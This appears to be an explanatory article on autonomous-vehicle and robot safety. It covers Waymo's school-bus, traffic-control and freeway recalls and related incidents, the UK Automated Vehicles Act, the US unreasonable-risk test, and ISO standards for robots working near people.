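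The prediction was wrong, but the more serious fault was that the rule against obstructing the bus outranked the rule to stay stopped for it. That ranking had caused no known trouble while the predictions were good, so testing the new predictions separately might not have exposed the problem. The cars could still detect people and avoid collisions, but the school-bus rule also protects a child hidden by the bus. A planner that accounts only for detected people has little basis for waiting when the road looks clear.

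Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions, so the fault had no effect on the injury figures. Every car ran the same software, so any of them could repeat the mistake when it met a school bus. Austin's school district recorded 19 violations. Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped operating at the times the district had requested.

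The update did not end the problem. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the National Transportation Safety Board, describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car stopped for a bus and asked a remote assistant whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past. This time the car had detected its uncertainty, but it had no protection against a wrong answer. Planners that ask people about their intentions have the same weakness.

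Five human drivers also passed the bus that morning. This makes the Waymo car's behaviour look less unusual but not acceptable, since all six vehicles should have stopped to protect the children. A fair comparison between Waymo cars and human drivers would count violations per encounter with a stopped bus, but the official documents do not give that rate for either group.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo finished the update. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March.

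### Later cases

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. According to NHTSA, this happened at drop-off time, with other children and a crossing guard nearby. Waymo reported minor injuries. Head Topics gives the car's speed as about 17 miles an hour, with a limit of 25. In the crash statistics this is one injured pedestrian, but investigators are asking whether the car should have slowed down before it could see her.

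AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a motoring site's summary of the recall filing, describes another case, a crash on 8 May at a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. The robotaxi stopped when an officer told it to. Passing traffic then blocked its view of the officer, and it rolled forward into a collision. The order still applied while the officer was out of sight, so the car needed to store it.

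Waymo recalled its software over this fault on 19 November and filed a second recall because its cars had entered closed freeway lanes. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that California had barred the cars from its freeways the week before, after several of them drove into active construction zones. Waymo then suspended freeway driving nationwide while it worked on a fix. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed lanes. The headline safety figures cover only surface streets, so they would not have included any.

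### What laws and standards require

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a self-driving vehicle to drive acceptably safely and with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. The government must publish safety principles that aim to make such vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". In 2025 it said it expected the whole Act to take effect in the second half of 2027.

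The standard of a careful and competent driver is higher than that of the average driver. Kalra and Paddock cite figures showing that alcohol was a factor in 41 per cent of fatal crashes in America, so a car that only matched the average would probably fall short. But the standard does not specify a crash rate, and nobody has measured one for careful and competent drivers. It is also unclear whether a vehicle has to meet the standard overall or in every kind of situation. Waymo's cars, for example, might pass an overall test on injuries but fail one on school buses.

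In the United States, NHTSA can order a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable risk to safety. Waymo similarly says it releases software only if there is an "absence of unreasonable risk". A regulator can apply this test before anybody is hurt, as the school-bus recall shows. But the law does not specify how much risk is unreasonable, or whether a large benefit to most road users can justify a new danger to a few.

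ISO 13482, published in 2014 for personal care robots, has been the main international standard for robots that work close to people outside factories. ISO has been revising it to cover service robots more widely. Manufacturers who follow the standard identify hazards, estimate the risks, reduce them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO's general guidance defines a tolerable risk as one that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values. Manufacturers still have to find out what those values are, and the patients who will encounter the robot may have no say in which risks are acceptable.

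Standards for industrial robots are more specific about contact. They set limits on force and pressure for different parts of the body, based largely on when healthy adults begin to feel pain. These limits are easy to test, but a push that is harmless to a factory worker could knock over a patient with a walking frame.

Many safety systems cut a robot's power in an emergency, but a humanoid balancing on two legs may then fall on someone. In 2025 ISO was drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must actively keep their balance. The draft covers industrial workplaces, where employers can train staff and keep visitors away, but a robot in a hospital corridor can't rely on either protection.
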